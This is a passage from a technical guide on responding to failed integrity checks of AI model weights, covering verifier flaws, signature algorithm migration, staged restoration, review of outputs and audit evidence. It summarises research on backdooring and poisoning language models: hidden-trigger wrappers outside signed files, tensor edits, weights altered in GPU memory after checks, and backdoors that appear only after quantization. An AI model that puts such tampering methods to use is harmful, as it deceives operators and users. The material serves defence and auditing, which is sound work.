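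Sigstore fixed the flaw in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. Organisations that install software through their operating system may get fixes later. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* lists the Cosign package in its "trixie" release as still vulnerable and classes the problem as minor.

Another Cosign flaw could produce a false "Verified OK" message. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-39395*, one command could accept signed claims that were malformed or of the wrong type, a flaw fixed in versions 2.6.3 and 3.0.6. These advisories concern Cosign, not Sigstore's separate model-signing library, but a model verifier could have similar flaws.

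After learning of a flaw, staff should update the verifier and list every model that passed under an affected version. How much they need to repeat depends on the flaw. For the log-entry problem, they could recheck the saved signature bundles without hashing any weights, if they had kept reliable records of the file hashes. If the flaw were in the hashing itself, they would have to read and hash every model again. If the updated verifier rejects a model that is already serving users, the organisation should treat the rejection like any other integrity failure.

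Staff can catch some of these mistakes earlier by running the verifier after each update on a small set of models made to fail the check. One could have a changed byte, another a signature from the wrong person, and a third a log entry from a different model. The verifier should reject all of them.

### Changing the signature algorithm

Replacing a key is enough only if the signature algorithm is sound. A weakness in the algorithm could let an attacker forge signatures for every key that uses it, without stealing the keys.

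On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each company's researchers had independently found mathematical flaws in some cryptographic methods used across the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies have brought their switch to post-quantum cryptography forward to the first half of 2027 and will switch critical systems earlier.

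Nobody can tell from the announcement whether model signatures are affected. The instructions for Sigstore's model-signing library use an elliptic-curve key, and for keys held in hardware devices, version 1.1.1 supports only NIST's elliptic curves. The announcement is a good reason to plan a change now, but not to reject existing signatures.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption and to build systems that can change algorithms easily (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For model signing, the likely replacement is ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Sigstore (2025) chose it over another standard, SLH-DSA, because its signatures are smaller, and planned to support it for signers' keys before changing its own services.

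Some of the groundwork is ready. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a central list of permitted algorithms, services with configurable restrictions, and a Go implementation of ML-DSA. But OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) warns that each component, including the certificate authority, the log and the trust root, needs its own plan.

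Signature size is one difficulty. OpenSSF lists a signature made with ML-DSA-65, a common variant, at 3,309 bytes, compared with about 70 for the elliptic-curve method. The difference is trivial beside a 140-gigabyte model, but 100 million signatures in a log would take up about 331 gigabytes instead of 7. Transparency.dev's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a plan to redesign Sigstore around the log instead of just swapping the algorithms.

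The log needs new signatures too. Transparency.dev warns that if an attacker can forge the signatures of a log and its witnesses (independent parties that confirm its contents), the log could show different records to different people without anyone noticing. Timestamps that use the weak algorithm would also become untrustworthy, so nobody could reliably tell genuine old signatures from forged ones. Producers should therefore re-sign important models before an algorithm fails. Pinned SHA-256 hashes are a useful backup as long as SHA-256 remains sound.

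No published plan seems to cover this change for model signatures, so the following order is inferred. Customers first update their verifiers to support ML-DSA, because an old verifier would reject the new signatures. Producers then sign each manifest with both the old algorithm and ML-DSA. Once every model in use has both signatures, customers require the ML-DSA signature. Until then, a verifier that accepts either signature is only as strong as the weaker algorithm, because an attacker can forge the old signature and leave out the new one.

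## When is it safe to put a model back into service?

An organisation can start to restore the model once it trusts its keys and verifier again. The quickest way is to download the files again, rerun the check and restart the servers once it passes. That may be enough if the download was interrupted and the files were never loaded. After most other failures, the organisation needs to do more, because the fault may recur and the suspect model may already have approved payments or written code.

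The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that teams recovering from an AI incident return to a secure version, test it thoroughly before production, restore service gradually with the required approvals, and monitor it more closely than usual. The six conditions below apply this general guidance to a failed integrity check, and their details are inferred.

1. The evidence supports a cause. The suspected cause should account for the exact difference between the files, for example because repeating a conversion job reproduces the wrong hash.
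2. The new copy comes from outside the suspected path. If the company's mirror may have altered the file, a second download through that mirror doesn't count.
3. A clean verifier passes the copy that the servers will load, and the manifest covers every file that can affect an answer.
4. The model passes behavioural tests with its production settings.
5. Someone who neither deployed the model nor carried out the repair approves its return.
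6. The model returns in stages, with closer monitoring.

A minor failure doesn't need all six. If the rejected file was empty and nothing loaded it, a written rule can replace the approval and the stages.

For a service that handles 1,000 requests an hour, the stages might look like this invented schedule:

| Stage | Requests | Duration | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copies of real requests, with answers that users never see | 4 hours | no tools |
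| 2 | 5% | 24 hours | tools can read but not change anything |
| 3 | 50% | 24 hours | a person approves actions that are hard to reverse |
| 4 | 100% | 2 weeks of extra monitoring | none beyond the usual ones |

In stage 2 the model answers 1,200 requests. If a fault spoils 1 answer in 1,000, the chance that at least one bad answer appears is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent, and somebody still has to notice it. If an attacker's edit affects only 1 answer in 100,000, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A staged release can therefore catch crude faults but will probably miss targeted ones, which is why the limits on tools matter. The engineer on call should be able to stop the release at any stage without asking anyone.

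### Going back, fetching again or rebuilding

| Remedy | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the last known good version | users need the service quickly | the older version may have a known weakness |
| Fetch the same version again | the fault was in a download, a cache or a disk | the source may still be bad |
| Rebuild the model | the organisation made the model itself from a sound source | the result may differ from the old file for harmless reasons |

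Returning to the last known good version is usually the best first step, because it makes the rest of the response less urgent. But the last version to pass the check isn't always the last known good one. If a thief may have had the producer's signing key since 3 March, the organisation should go back to a version that passed before that date, unless an independent record confirms a newer one. It should restore the whole folder, because nobody has tested the old weights with a newer template.

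Fetching the model again is the natural fix for a truncated shard or files corrupted by a bad disk. If the old disk or memory may be faulty, the new copy should go on different hardware.

Rebuilding makes most sense for a derived model, such as a quantized one, whose signed source is sound. Whether the new file will match the old one depends on how much the builder recorded. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four popular repositories, using the publisher's full-precision weights and the llama.cpp release it named. With that information alone, they reproduced only one file. After they added a compiler setting and the precision of each tensor, which they read from the published file, seven files matched on an x86 machine and five on an Apple machine. The eighth came from an older release and matched in none of the six configurations they tried.

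Liu and Tsai also failed to recreate one of the inputs, the importance matrix. This is a table of statistics, made by running the model on sample text, that helps the quantization program decide which weights need the most accuracy. When they recomputed the matrix from the same model and text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. A file built with the new matrix differed from the published file in 141 of 335 tensors. An organisation that quantizes its own models should therefore keep the matrix and its hash, as well as the text that produced it.

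A rebuilt file that doesn't match the old one may still be sound, but the organisation should treat it as a new model, with its own tests, version number and signature.

### Why signing the mismatched files is the worst remedy

An organisation that can sign models can make almost any failed integrity check pass by hashing the files on disk, writing a new manifest and signing it. In the toy model, the new manifest would list e01b57c4 for the configuration file, so the altered file would pass and the genuine one would fail.

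If an attacker altered the model, an engineer who signs it again gives it the valid signature it lacked. Every verifier that accepts the organisation's signature will then load the altered model, including those at customers who don't know about the incident. Overriding the failed check is much safer because the override expires within hours, whereas the signature works until every verifier stops accepting it.

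Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on a quantized file identifies who signed it but does not establish that the file is faithful to the original. An honest engineer who signs an unexplained file therefore unintentionally gives false assurance.

Replacing a pinned hash with the failed file's hash has the same effect inside one organisation, and it's easier to do unnoticed.

Sometimes the change was deliberate and correct. For example, a colleague may have raised the input limit and forgotten to issue a new release. In that case, staff should review the difference, apply the change to a verified copy, give the result a new version number and sign it. Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of everything used in the conversion, so that others can repeat it and compare the results.

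### Files outside the signature

A model can pass its second check and still misbehave if the altered file isn't in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested this in 2026 on fifteen models, in 75 combinations of model and attack setting. The attack left the weights unchanged and instead used a settings file and a wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and edits the answer.

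The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings file contained two hashes. Neither file looked obviously malicious on its own. When the model ran, the wrapper recomputed both hashes, one from the marker and a secret key, and the other from its own text. If both matched the stored hashes, the wrapper changed the model's answer, for example by adding a banner.

On the five models in the main comparison, the altered answer got through 91 to 100 per cent of the time without defences, and 75 to 82 per cent of the time when the weights were signed but the wrapper and settings were not. It's hard to see why a signature that doesn't cover the altered files would reduce the rate at all. The paper attributes imperfect rates to things like output formatting and filtering, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the fact that the attack usually worked despite the signatures.

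Benchmark scores hardly moved (accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 79.9 to 79.3 per cent), so a general test could easily miss a change like this. The secret key came from the running system, for example from an environment variable, and was not in either file. A test machine without that variable would show normal answers. Behavioural tests should therefore use the production wrapper and settings, with dummy passwords in place of real ones.

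*BadEngram* (2026) gives another example of how a check can miss tampering when it covers only part of a model. The attack targets models that keep some of their knowledge in a separate memory table. It changes the six tensors that feed this memory into the rest of the model but not the table itself, so a check of the table alone would pass. The paper's verifier, which covers every file, accepted the signed model, rejected the altered one and identified exactly the six changed tensors.

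### Quantized weights that nobody signed

If the server verifies the producer's original weights and then loads somebody else's quantized version, the pass concerns a file that isn't in use.

In principle the customer could repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai found that 148 of the 198 popular repositories they examined provided the source weights and any importance matrix. But if the rebuilt file differs, the customer can't tell a harmless difference from tampering without a record of the compiler and processor settings.

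Even a tiny difference can change a model's output. The embedding edit that Liu and Tsai's statistics did not detect changed a single row by very small amounts, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method worked on a second prompt and failed on a third.

An organisation has two good ways to restore a quantized model. It can use a copy whose hash it recorded before the incident, or quantize the verified original on its own machine. Downloading the model again from the converter's page is less safe, because the converter may be the source of the problem.

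### Changes after the model has loaded

Verifiers usually read files from disk, but the model runs from the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, describes how an attacker can wait until the check has finished, then change the weights on their way to the GPU or after they arrive. The paper lists several routes, including memory-corruption bugs and malicious devices that can access GPU memory directly. Stojaczyk and Tinoco's demonstration with a malicious library used the same gap between disk and GPU memory.

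Hashing the weights inside the GPU narrows it. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to do this and tested it on five models, the largest being GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. Sentry's fastest method for computing a tree of hashes was usually 11 to 269 times faster than ordinary hashing on the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA3, whereas most model manifests use SHA-256. With SHA-256, the gain on the same GPU was at most about 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that hash function.

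The fastest method needed 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler one needed enough for a second copy of the model. Four different NVIDIA GPUs computed the same hashes.

These results are encouraging, but GPT2-XL is much smaller than a 140-gigabyte model. Running Sentry again later could catch a change made after loading, though this is an inference. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check is secure, and an attacker who controls it could report a false hash. Sentry hashes only the weights, so the templates and settings still need an ordinary check.

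The Intel Labs design supports repeated checks while the model is in use. The paper describes the speedup only in general terms, as a reduction from minutes to seconds for a typical 100-gigabyte model. It lists hardware attestation, in which the processor proves that the check ran properly, as a future capability. For now, neither system can prove that the model in memory is still the one that passed the check.

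*SILK* (2026) points out that authenticating a model when it loads doesn't protect its weights or intermediate results from changing during use, since chips keep moving both through memory. It proposes a chip design that builds small checks into the numbers themselves and holds back results until the full check is complete.

Servers also cache intermediate results to reuse when several prompts begin the same way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) shows that a corrupted block of this cache can affect later requests. It proposes hashing each block when the server saves it and checking the hash at every reuse. If the hash doesn't match, the server discards the block and recomputes it from clean weights. That check would accept a block that the suspect model computed, because the block hasn't changed since it was saved. Staff should therefore delete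 all saved blocks, including any on disk, before the restored model starts.

Most organisations should start the restored model on a freshly installed machine, verify the software libraries as well as the model, and restart periodically from verified files.

### Faults from before the signature

A signature can't reveal a fault that was already in the model when the producer signed it. The best measurements of such faults cover broken models rather than malicious ones. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files for coding models from Ollama's official library. The test started with 15 programming tasks for each model, and models that did very badly were then tested on a full set of 164.

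Six files solved none of the 164 tasks, and a seventh solved only six. All seven still produced text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing to answer, so a monitor that only measures response times would have reported a healthy service.

Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so the recipe itself had produced models that didn't work, rather than file corruption. Adding an importance matrix raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score at three levels of quantization from 0 to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks. If an organisation restored the original files of such a model, the hashes would match but the service would still be useless.

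A malicious model can pass in the same way. Liu and Tsai cite an attack in which the publisher prepares the full-precision weights so that the harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. Nobody tampers with the later steps, so repeating the conversion reproduces the harmful file exactly.

### Choosing behavioural tests

A short test is enough to find a model that doesn't work at all. Patodiya's 15-task test takes about 30 seconds per file, and none of the 66 passing files sampled was useless. The tasks should match the model's job, so a model that sorts medical scans needs a test that uses scans with known answers.

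Staff need to check the model against a fixed minimum score as well as against related versions. In Patodiya's study, 12 versions of one small model each solved between one and six of the 15 tasks. Comparing them with each other revealed no problem because they all performed similarly poorly.

Measuring perplexity is an easy extra test. In *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), one unusable model had a perplexity about 2,400 times the baseline's. But the paper found that small, heavily quantized models can lose the ability to define rare words while still writing fluently. It recommends testing the abilities users depend on and treats perplexity only as a way to catch unusable files.

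Replaying old prompts is a more sensitive test when the organisation is restoring exactly the same version. Before any incident, staff save a few hundred prompts and the model's answers, with random sampling turned off. After restoring the model, they rerun the prompts and compare the answers character by character. Patodiya repeated 225 answers on a second machine with the same type of graphics card and the same software, and every one matched. A difference after a restoration could come from a changed wrapper, library or setting that the hash check didn't cover, or from something harmless, such as a different GPU or a software update. It needs an explanation but doesn't prove tampering. Applying replay to incident recovery is an inference.

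Staff should also run tests based on what the investigation found. If it uncovered an edit that affected one subject, they should ask the restored model about that subject. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to repeat the original attack before returning a system to production.

None of these tests can show that a model has no hidden trigger, because testers can't try every prompt. The tests will probably all miss a backdoor that reacts to one unusual phrase. The organisation has to trust the producer enough to accept that risk.

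### What the model did during the exposure window

Restoring a sound model doesn't undo what the suspect one did. The exposure window runs from the last passing check to the moment the suspect model stopped serving. If a model passed its last check at 08:00 on Monday and staff stopped it at 16:00 on Thursday, the window is 80 hours. At 1,000 requests an hour, the model answered 80,000 requests in that time. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 4,000 hours, about two years of one person's work.

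Logs can narrow the search. If they show that the files changed only once, at 14:00 on Tuesday, the altered model was in service for at most 50 of the 80 hours. If 8 of the 20 replicas restarted just after that, while the other 12 kept Monday's weights in memory, about 20,000 requests reached the altered model. Staff should check those first. They can set the other 60,000 aside only if the logs were stored where an intruder couldn't edit them.

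There seems to be no published ranking for this review, so the order below is inferred from how quickly the harm can spread and how hard it is to reverse. The amounts are invented.

| Order | What to review | Amount | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actions by AI agents, such as payments, deletions and changed permissions | 400 requests | reverse them where possible and warn the people affected |
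| 2 | code that the model wrote | 2,600 requests, which led to 180 changes now in use | remove or review each change, starting with code that handles passwords |
| 3 | decisions about people, such as loans, hiring and medical priority | 1,000 requests | have a person decide again, and tell anyone whose result changes |
| 4 | credentials within the model's reach | 6 | search access logs for misuse |
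| 5 | derived models | 2 | withdraw them and rebuild from a sound copy |
| 6 | ordinary answers | 76,000 requests | search, take samples and tell users |

Replacing credentials is fourth only because staff should have done it during quarantine. If they didn't, it comes first. The order also changes when a delay could injure someone. A hospital should start with the scans that the suspect model ranked lowest and no radiologist has read.

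The work in the first three rows takes about 290 hours, assuming 5 minutes per agent action, 30 minutes per code change and 10 minutes per decision. Eight people could finish it in a week, and the most urgent row takes only 33 hours.

There are too many ordinary answers to read them all, and a random sample can miss an edit that affects only a few. If 300 sampled answers are all fine, fewer than about 1 per cent of the 76,000 are probably bad. But if the attacker changed the answers about one company, and only 20 people asked about it, a sample of 300 would have about an 8 per cent chance of including any of those answers. If the investigation has identified the subject of an edit, searching the logs for it is far better than sampling.

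If the subject is unknown, staff can run the logged prompts through both the suspect model and a sound copy on an isolated machine, with random sampling turned off. Answers that differ in meaning show where to look. At 1,000 requests an hour, this takes 76 hours for each model. Small changes in the weights can alter the wording of many harmless answers, so people still have to read some of the results.

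All of this depends on what the organisation logged. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording prompts, full answers, the model's version and each tool call. It notes that a model generally won't give the same answer twice, so a later rerun can't replace the original record. It also advises tracking which user inputs end up in training data.

Derived models need different repairs depending on how somebody made them:

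- A quantized copy is the easiest case. Staff can discard it and quantize the sound model again.
- A fine-tuned model may have inherited the altered weights. The safest repair is to repeat the training from the sound model, using the same data.
- A LoRA adapter is a small separate set of weights, so staff could attach it to the sound model. It learned to work with the altered one, though, and retraining it is safer.
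- A distilled model learned from the suspect model's answers. Staff have to replace the answers from the exposure window and then train the model again.

Other systems can also hold text the suspect model wrote. An agent may have saved notes, and a company search tool may have indexed a summary. If the notes or summary remain, the restored model will read them and may repeat the error.

### When the cause stays unknown

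Some failures are never explained, and keeping a model out of service forever is rarely sensible. An organisation can restore a model without knowing the cause of the failure if it has made sure that none of the remaining possible causes can harm the restored service. Suppose one bit of shard 17 changed and all the hardware tests passed. The cause could still be a brief memory fault or a deliberate edit. If the organisation reloads the model from the producer's own copy onto a different server, with new storage and new credentials, neither a faulty part nor an intruder's old access should affect it.

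If the cause is still unknown, the suspect version should stay out of service when an unknown party signed it, when a template or script has new lines that nobody can explain, or when similar failures keep appearing on unrelated systems. These are signs that someone may still have access. The version should also stay out of service if the only available copy comes from the suspected source. Users can run the last known good version in the meantime.

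The person who accepts an unknown cause should have the authority to accept the harm it could do. For a model that drafts newsletters, that might be the duty security officer. For one that sorts brain scans, it should be a senior executive with clinical advice. The record might look like this invented example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | unknown |
| Known difference | one bit in one weight of shard 17; all other files match |
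| Tests that found no cause | disk and memory tests, storage logs, login records, a second verifier |
| Explanations still possible | a brief hardware fault; an edit that left no log entry |
| Why service can resume | the producer's copy passed on a new server, and staff have replaced the storage and credentials |
| Past outputs | staff reviewed all agent actions, code changes and decisions from the 80 hours |
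| Accepted by | head of security, who took no part in the repair |
| Extra precautions | hash every replica's files daily for 30 days; keep the failed shard for a year |
| Reopen the case if | another file changes on the old server, or the same bit changes anywhere else |
| Review date | 30 days after the model returns |

The last two entries keep the acceptance from becoming permanent by default. On the review date, someone has to look at the 30 days of hashes and decide whether to close the case, extend the checks or restart the investigation.

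## What evidence should an auditor expect to see?

An auditor usually arrives months after a failed check, when the servers have restarted many times and the engineer on duty that night may have left. The records have to answer three separate questions:

- Does the organisation have a suitable control, meaning a check on its models and a set response when the check fails?
- Does the control cover every route by which a model reaches service?
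- Did it work throughout the period under audit?

An organisation may have an excellent policy that covers only its main cluster, while a research team serves a model from a rented machine that nobody checks. Or every server may have a verifier, but somebody switched them all off from March to June. SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on a company's security controls, come in two types for a similar reason. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

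### Evidence for each question

No published standard seems to list the evidence an auditor should expect after a failed model check. This list combines items from several standards with inferences from the earlier steps.

| Question | Evidence | What would make it weak |
|---|---|---|
| Does a control exist? | approved policy with the accepted signing identities and the response to each kind of failure | it covers software in general and never mentions models |
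| | the verifier's actual settings, with a history of changes | they differ from the policy |
| Does it cover every route? | inventory of deployed models, with hashes, owners and servers | a team wrote it from memory |
| Did it work? | verifier logs of passes as well as failures | only failures are there |
| | alerts and tickets | some failures have no ticket |
| | custody records and a report on the cause | the failed copy has gone |
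| | overrides, with approvers and expiry times | an override outlived its expiry time |
| | approval to restore the model | the approver also did the repair |
| | follow-up actions | they have no owner or deadline |

The settings matter more than the policy because they control what the server does. With Sigstore's Kubernetes operator, staff write the model's path, the signature and the accepted signer into a resource that they can keep under version control. An auditor can then compare earlier settings with current ones. The auditor also needs to see the annotations on individual pods, since these can weaken the check.

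The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an inventory of all production models with their owners, data and risks. The inventory should also include a hash of each model's manifest, so that one value identifies the whole set of files. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to check that such an inventory is complete by comparing it with training logs and deployment pipelines. A customer that only runs other companies' models could use download logs and cloud bills instead. If the organisation pays for a GPU server that isn't in the inventory, somebody may be serving an unchecked model there.

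An auditor needs different evidence for a model that runs on its provider's servers, because the customer has no files to hash. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* (April 2026 draft), a chapter of the AI standard from the security non-profit OWASP, requires the customer's logs to contain the exact model identifier that the provider returned, or a note that it returned none. If the provider reveals too little to identify the model, the draft requires a high-assurance system to refuse to use it or get explicit approval.

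The documentation for Sigstore's signing library describes detailed tracing of signing operations but not of verification, so an organisation should plan to keep its own log of each verification result. A useful entry contains the time, the server, the model's version and manifest hash, the accepted signer, the verifier's version and settings, and the result of each stage.

### A complete incident record

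The invented record below completes the hospital example, in which a model that sorts brain scans failed its check because one number had changed. A real record would name the people as well as their roles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Last passing check | 12 May 2026, 06:05, on node 2 |
| Failed check | 12 May, 22:14, on node 5, which was replacing node 2 after it shut down for maintenance at 22:00 |
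| Verifier's result | valid signature from the expected signer; config.json expected 3fa8826b, found e01b57c4; the other two files match |
| Severity | level 2 at 22:14; level 4 at 22:40, when the model entered service under an override |
| People told | duty engineer 22:16; duty security officer 22:27; senior executive 22:55; lawyer 23:30 |
| First actions | 22:19: engineer blocked the altered file and stopped retries and clean-up jobs |
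| Evidence | 22:31: engineer copied the model folder, logs, settings and trust root; 22:50: custodian took over the master copy; the altered file's hash stayed e01b57c4 |
| Override | this model on node 5 only, 22:40 to 06:00; approved by the duty clinical lead and duty security officer because the previous version had a flaw and no radiologist was free to sort scans; ended automatically |
| Cause | established 13 May, 11:20: at 16:52 on 12 May, an engineer who was testing over-long inputs edited the production copy by mistake; the same edit to a good copy gives e01b57c4 |
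| Exposure window | 12 May, 06:05, to 13 May, 06:00; the altered file was in use only from 22:40, because node 2 never reloaded its files |
| Outputs reviewed | all 61 scans sorted overnight; radiologists had read them by 09:30 and found no bleed that the order had delayed; a sound copy gives the same order |
| Interruption | 22:00 to 22:40, radiologists read scans in order of arrival; 06:00 to 15:10, manual sorting |
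| Outside reports | none; the lawyer recorded the reasons on 13 May |
| Restoration | 13 May, 15:10: a fresh copy from the producer passed a clean verifier and a test on 200 scans with known answers; approved by the head of clinical safety, who took no part in the repair; radiologists checked the order for two more days |
| Follow-up 1 | remove test accounts' write access to production storage; platform lead; due 20 May, done 18 May |
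| Follow-up 2 | keep a sound fallback version on every node; service owner; due 12 June, done 9 June |
| Follow-up 3 | arrange a radiologist for manual sorting at night; clinical lead; due 30 June, done 8 July |
| Closed | 9 July, by the head of assurance |

An auditor can check much of this against systems that the response team doesn't control. The hospital's imaging system should show 61 scans between 22:40 and 06:00, and the storage log should show a write at 16:52. The master copy in the evidence store should still have the hash e01b57c4. To check the first follow-up action, the auditor can ask someone to try writing to production storage with a test account.

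The record also has weaknesses that an auditor should raise. The third follow-up action was eight days late, and during those days the hospital might have needed another override if the model had failed at night. The storage log identifies an account, but there is no record of how staff confirmed who was using it. Test accounts may also have been able to alter other models, but the record doesn't show that anyone checked them.

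### Matching running models to passing checks

This test shows most directly whether the control covers every route. The auditor gets a list of running replicas from Kubernetes itself, without relying on the team's inventory, and looks for a passing check with the same manifest hash from before each replica started. For an organisation with 64 replicas, the results might be:

| Result | Replicas | Next step |
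|---|---|---|
| a pass with the same hash | 59 | none |
| a failed check with an override | 1 | check who approved it and when it expires |
| a pass, but with a different hash | 2 | find out whether the files changed after the check |
| no check on record | 2 | find the route that the control missed |

Where possible, someone should rehash the files on each replica, since a folder labeled with the right hash may contain the wrong files. Even a new hash covers only the files on disk, not the weights in memory.

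The list covers only one moment, so a model that ran unchecked in April won't appear on it in November. To cover the whole year, the auditor can compare the number of times model servers started with the number of verifier results. If each start should have produced a result, and there were 5,200 starts but only 5,163 results, 37 starts need an explanation. Kubernetes deletes event records after about an hour by default, so this comparison works only if the organisation has been exporting them all year.

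### Following failures from alert to closure

An organisation with 300 deliveries a month and the invented failure rate of 1 in 100 would have about 36 failures a year. If 3 were severe, the auditor should read all 3 and at least a sample of the other 33. If staff closed 4 of those 33 improperly, a random sample of 10 has about a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Reading all 33 at an hour each would take about a week, which may be worthwhile in the first year.

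The auditor should sample failures from the verifier's log rather than the ticket system, because the ticket system won't include failures that nobody opened a ticket for. For each failure, the auditor traces the alert, the ticket, the saved evidence, the cause and the closure. Someone other than the person who deployed the model should have cleared the failure, and the timestamps should be in a plausible order. A ticket that closes before its alert arrives may mean only that two clocks were out of sync, which is one reason the Cloud Security Alliance wants all the systems involved to use a reliable time source.

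The auditor should also sample some passed checks, especially those that came minutes after a failure on the same model. In those cases, the auditor should ask whether staff compared the copy that failed with the one that passed.

### Loading an altered model on purpose

Records show how the control handled the failures that occurred, and a deliberate test can cover other kinds. Malware protection offers a precedent. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, a listing from the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, includes a NIST control that calls for introducing known harmless code and confirming that the system detects it and reports an incident. Applying this to models is an inference.

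The test should use a small model on a separate cluster with no users and no access to production storage. Each row below is one run:

| Change to the test model or its set-up | Expected result |
|---|---|
| none | the model loads |
| one character in the configuration file | the server refuses it, and the alert names the file |
| delete the signature | the server refuses it |
| sign it with a key that the policy doesn't accept | the server refuses it |
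| add a text file that the manifest doesn't list | the server refuses it |
| make the verifier's trust root unavailable | the server refuses it after a limited number of retries |
| leave off the label that triggers the check | the cluster refuses the pod |

The test needs the unaltered model, because a server that refused every model would pass all the other rows. A cluster that uses Sigstore's operator without an extra admission rule fails the last row.

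Someone must also respond when a model is refused, so the alert should go to the person actually on call. One manager can know about the test in advance, and the auditor measures how long someone takes to respond and open a ticket. A test cluster may be stricter than production, so the auditor should compare the verifier version and settings in both. The result applies to production only if they match.

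### Why a year without failures needs explaining

A year with no failed checks can be genuine, particularly in a small organisation with reliable downloads. An organisation that receives 40 models a year has a 67 per cent chance of no failures even if 1 in 100 deliveries fails for a harmless reason. With 3,600 deliveries a year, the chance is about 1 in 5 quadrillion at that failure rate, about 3 per cent if 1 in 1,000 fails, and 70 per cent if 1 in 10,000 fails.

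It can also have worse explanations:

- The check never ran, or somebody switched it off.
- The verifier crashed and the server loaded the model anyway.
- Automatic retries replaced each failed copy, and the log kept only the final result.
- Engineers treated failures as ordinary deployment problems and never reported them.
- The log deletes its entries after 30 days.

Logs of passing checks can show whether the check ran on every delivery. If there were 3,600 deliveries and the log holds 3,600 first attempts that all passed, the check ran every time. If the log records only failures and is empty, an auditor can't tell whether every delivery passed or no verifier was running. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines recommend logging both successes and failures. The altered-model test shows whether the verifier could have rejected anything, since one that accepts every model would also produce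 3,600 passes.

### Logs that the same administrator can edit

An administrator whose account controls both the servers and the log could deploy a model, see the check fail, turn off enforcement to meet a deadline, and delete the failed entry. The remaining records would look perfect. An intruder who stole that account could do the same. The log might still be accurate, but it's weak evidence because the person it might incriminate could have changed it.

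The usual remedy is to send each log entry immediately to a separate store where entries can't be changed until a set date. People who deploy models shouldn't administer that store. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends write-once or append-only storage where feasible, separate access for different functions, alerts on unauthorised changes and a record of everyone who reads the logs.

A hash chain can make later edits visible. The logging program hashes each entry together with the previous result:

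h₁ = SHA-256(entry 1)
h₂ = SHA-256(h₁ and entry 2)
h₃ = SHA-256(h₂ and entry 3)

If someone deletes entry 2, the program can no longer reproduce h₃. But an administrator who controls the whole log could recompute the chain after the deletion, so someone outside the team should receive the latest hash every day. If an auditor has Monday's final hash, any change made to Monday's entries on Tuesday will cause a mismatch.

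A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never written, so the auditor has to compare the log with an independent record, such as the storage provider's list of downloads or the count of server starts.

### NIST SP 800-53 and control SI-7

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US government systems must draw on and many companies follow voluntarily. NIST issued the current version, Release 5.2.0, on 27 August 2025 (*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, 2020). The companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, has the same release number (NIST, 2025).

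SI-7 is the closest match for a failed model check. Its optional enhancements cover more of the response. Class D has the most controls of the three cloud service classes in FedRAMP's listing.

| Control | What it requires | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | tools to detect unauthorised changes, and actions to take when they do | C and D |
| SI-7(1) | checks at start-up or at other chosen moments | C and D |
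| SI-7(2) | automatic notice to chosen people when a check finds a discrepancy | D |
| SI-7(5) | an automatic response, such as a shutdown or restart | D |
| SI-7(7) | inclusion of chosen unauthorised changes in incident response | C and D |
| SI-7(8) | the ability to audit a possible violation and create a record or alert | none |
| SI-7(15) | cryptographic authentication of chosen software before installation | D |

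SI-7 leaves much for the organisation to specify, including which software and information the control covers. An organisation that lists only its operating-system files can satisfy SI-7 without ever checking a model, so an auditor should read that list before looking at any logs.

The response that the organization fills in for SI-7(5) also matters. STIGViewer's *Automated Response to Integrity Violations* reproduces NIST's explanation of the enhancement, which gives reversing the changes, halting the system and triggering an audit alert as examples. Even a server in warn mode could arguably satisfy SI-7(5), since it raises an alert. For SI-7(2), STIGViewer's *Automated Notifications of Integrity Violations* reports that NIST's suggested recipients include business owners, system owners, administrators, developers and security officers. That supports notifying the service owner as well as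 the security team.

SI-7 requires action when a tool detects an unauthorised change, but a missing signature or a crashed verifier may not count as a change. An organisation can close this gap by requiring a response to any result other than a pass. It could also use SI-17, which requires fail-safe procedures for failures the organisation lists, although SI-17 isn't in any FedRAMP class.

Release 5.2.0 added SI-2(7), which requires the organisation to find the root cause, act on it and monitor whether the action works. The wording would fit a failed model check, but NIST's announcement presents the control as a review of problems with software updates. The control also isn't in any FedRAMP class.

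### NIST's AI control overlays

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with two examples: maintenance forecasting and job applicant screening. The outline lists SI-7, SI-7(5) and SI-17 among its proposed controls but gives no AI-specific guidance for them.

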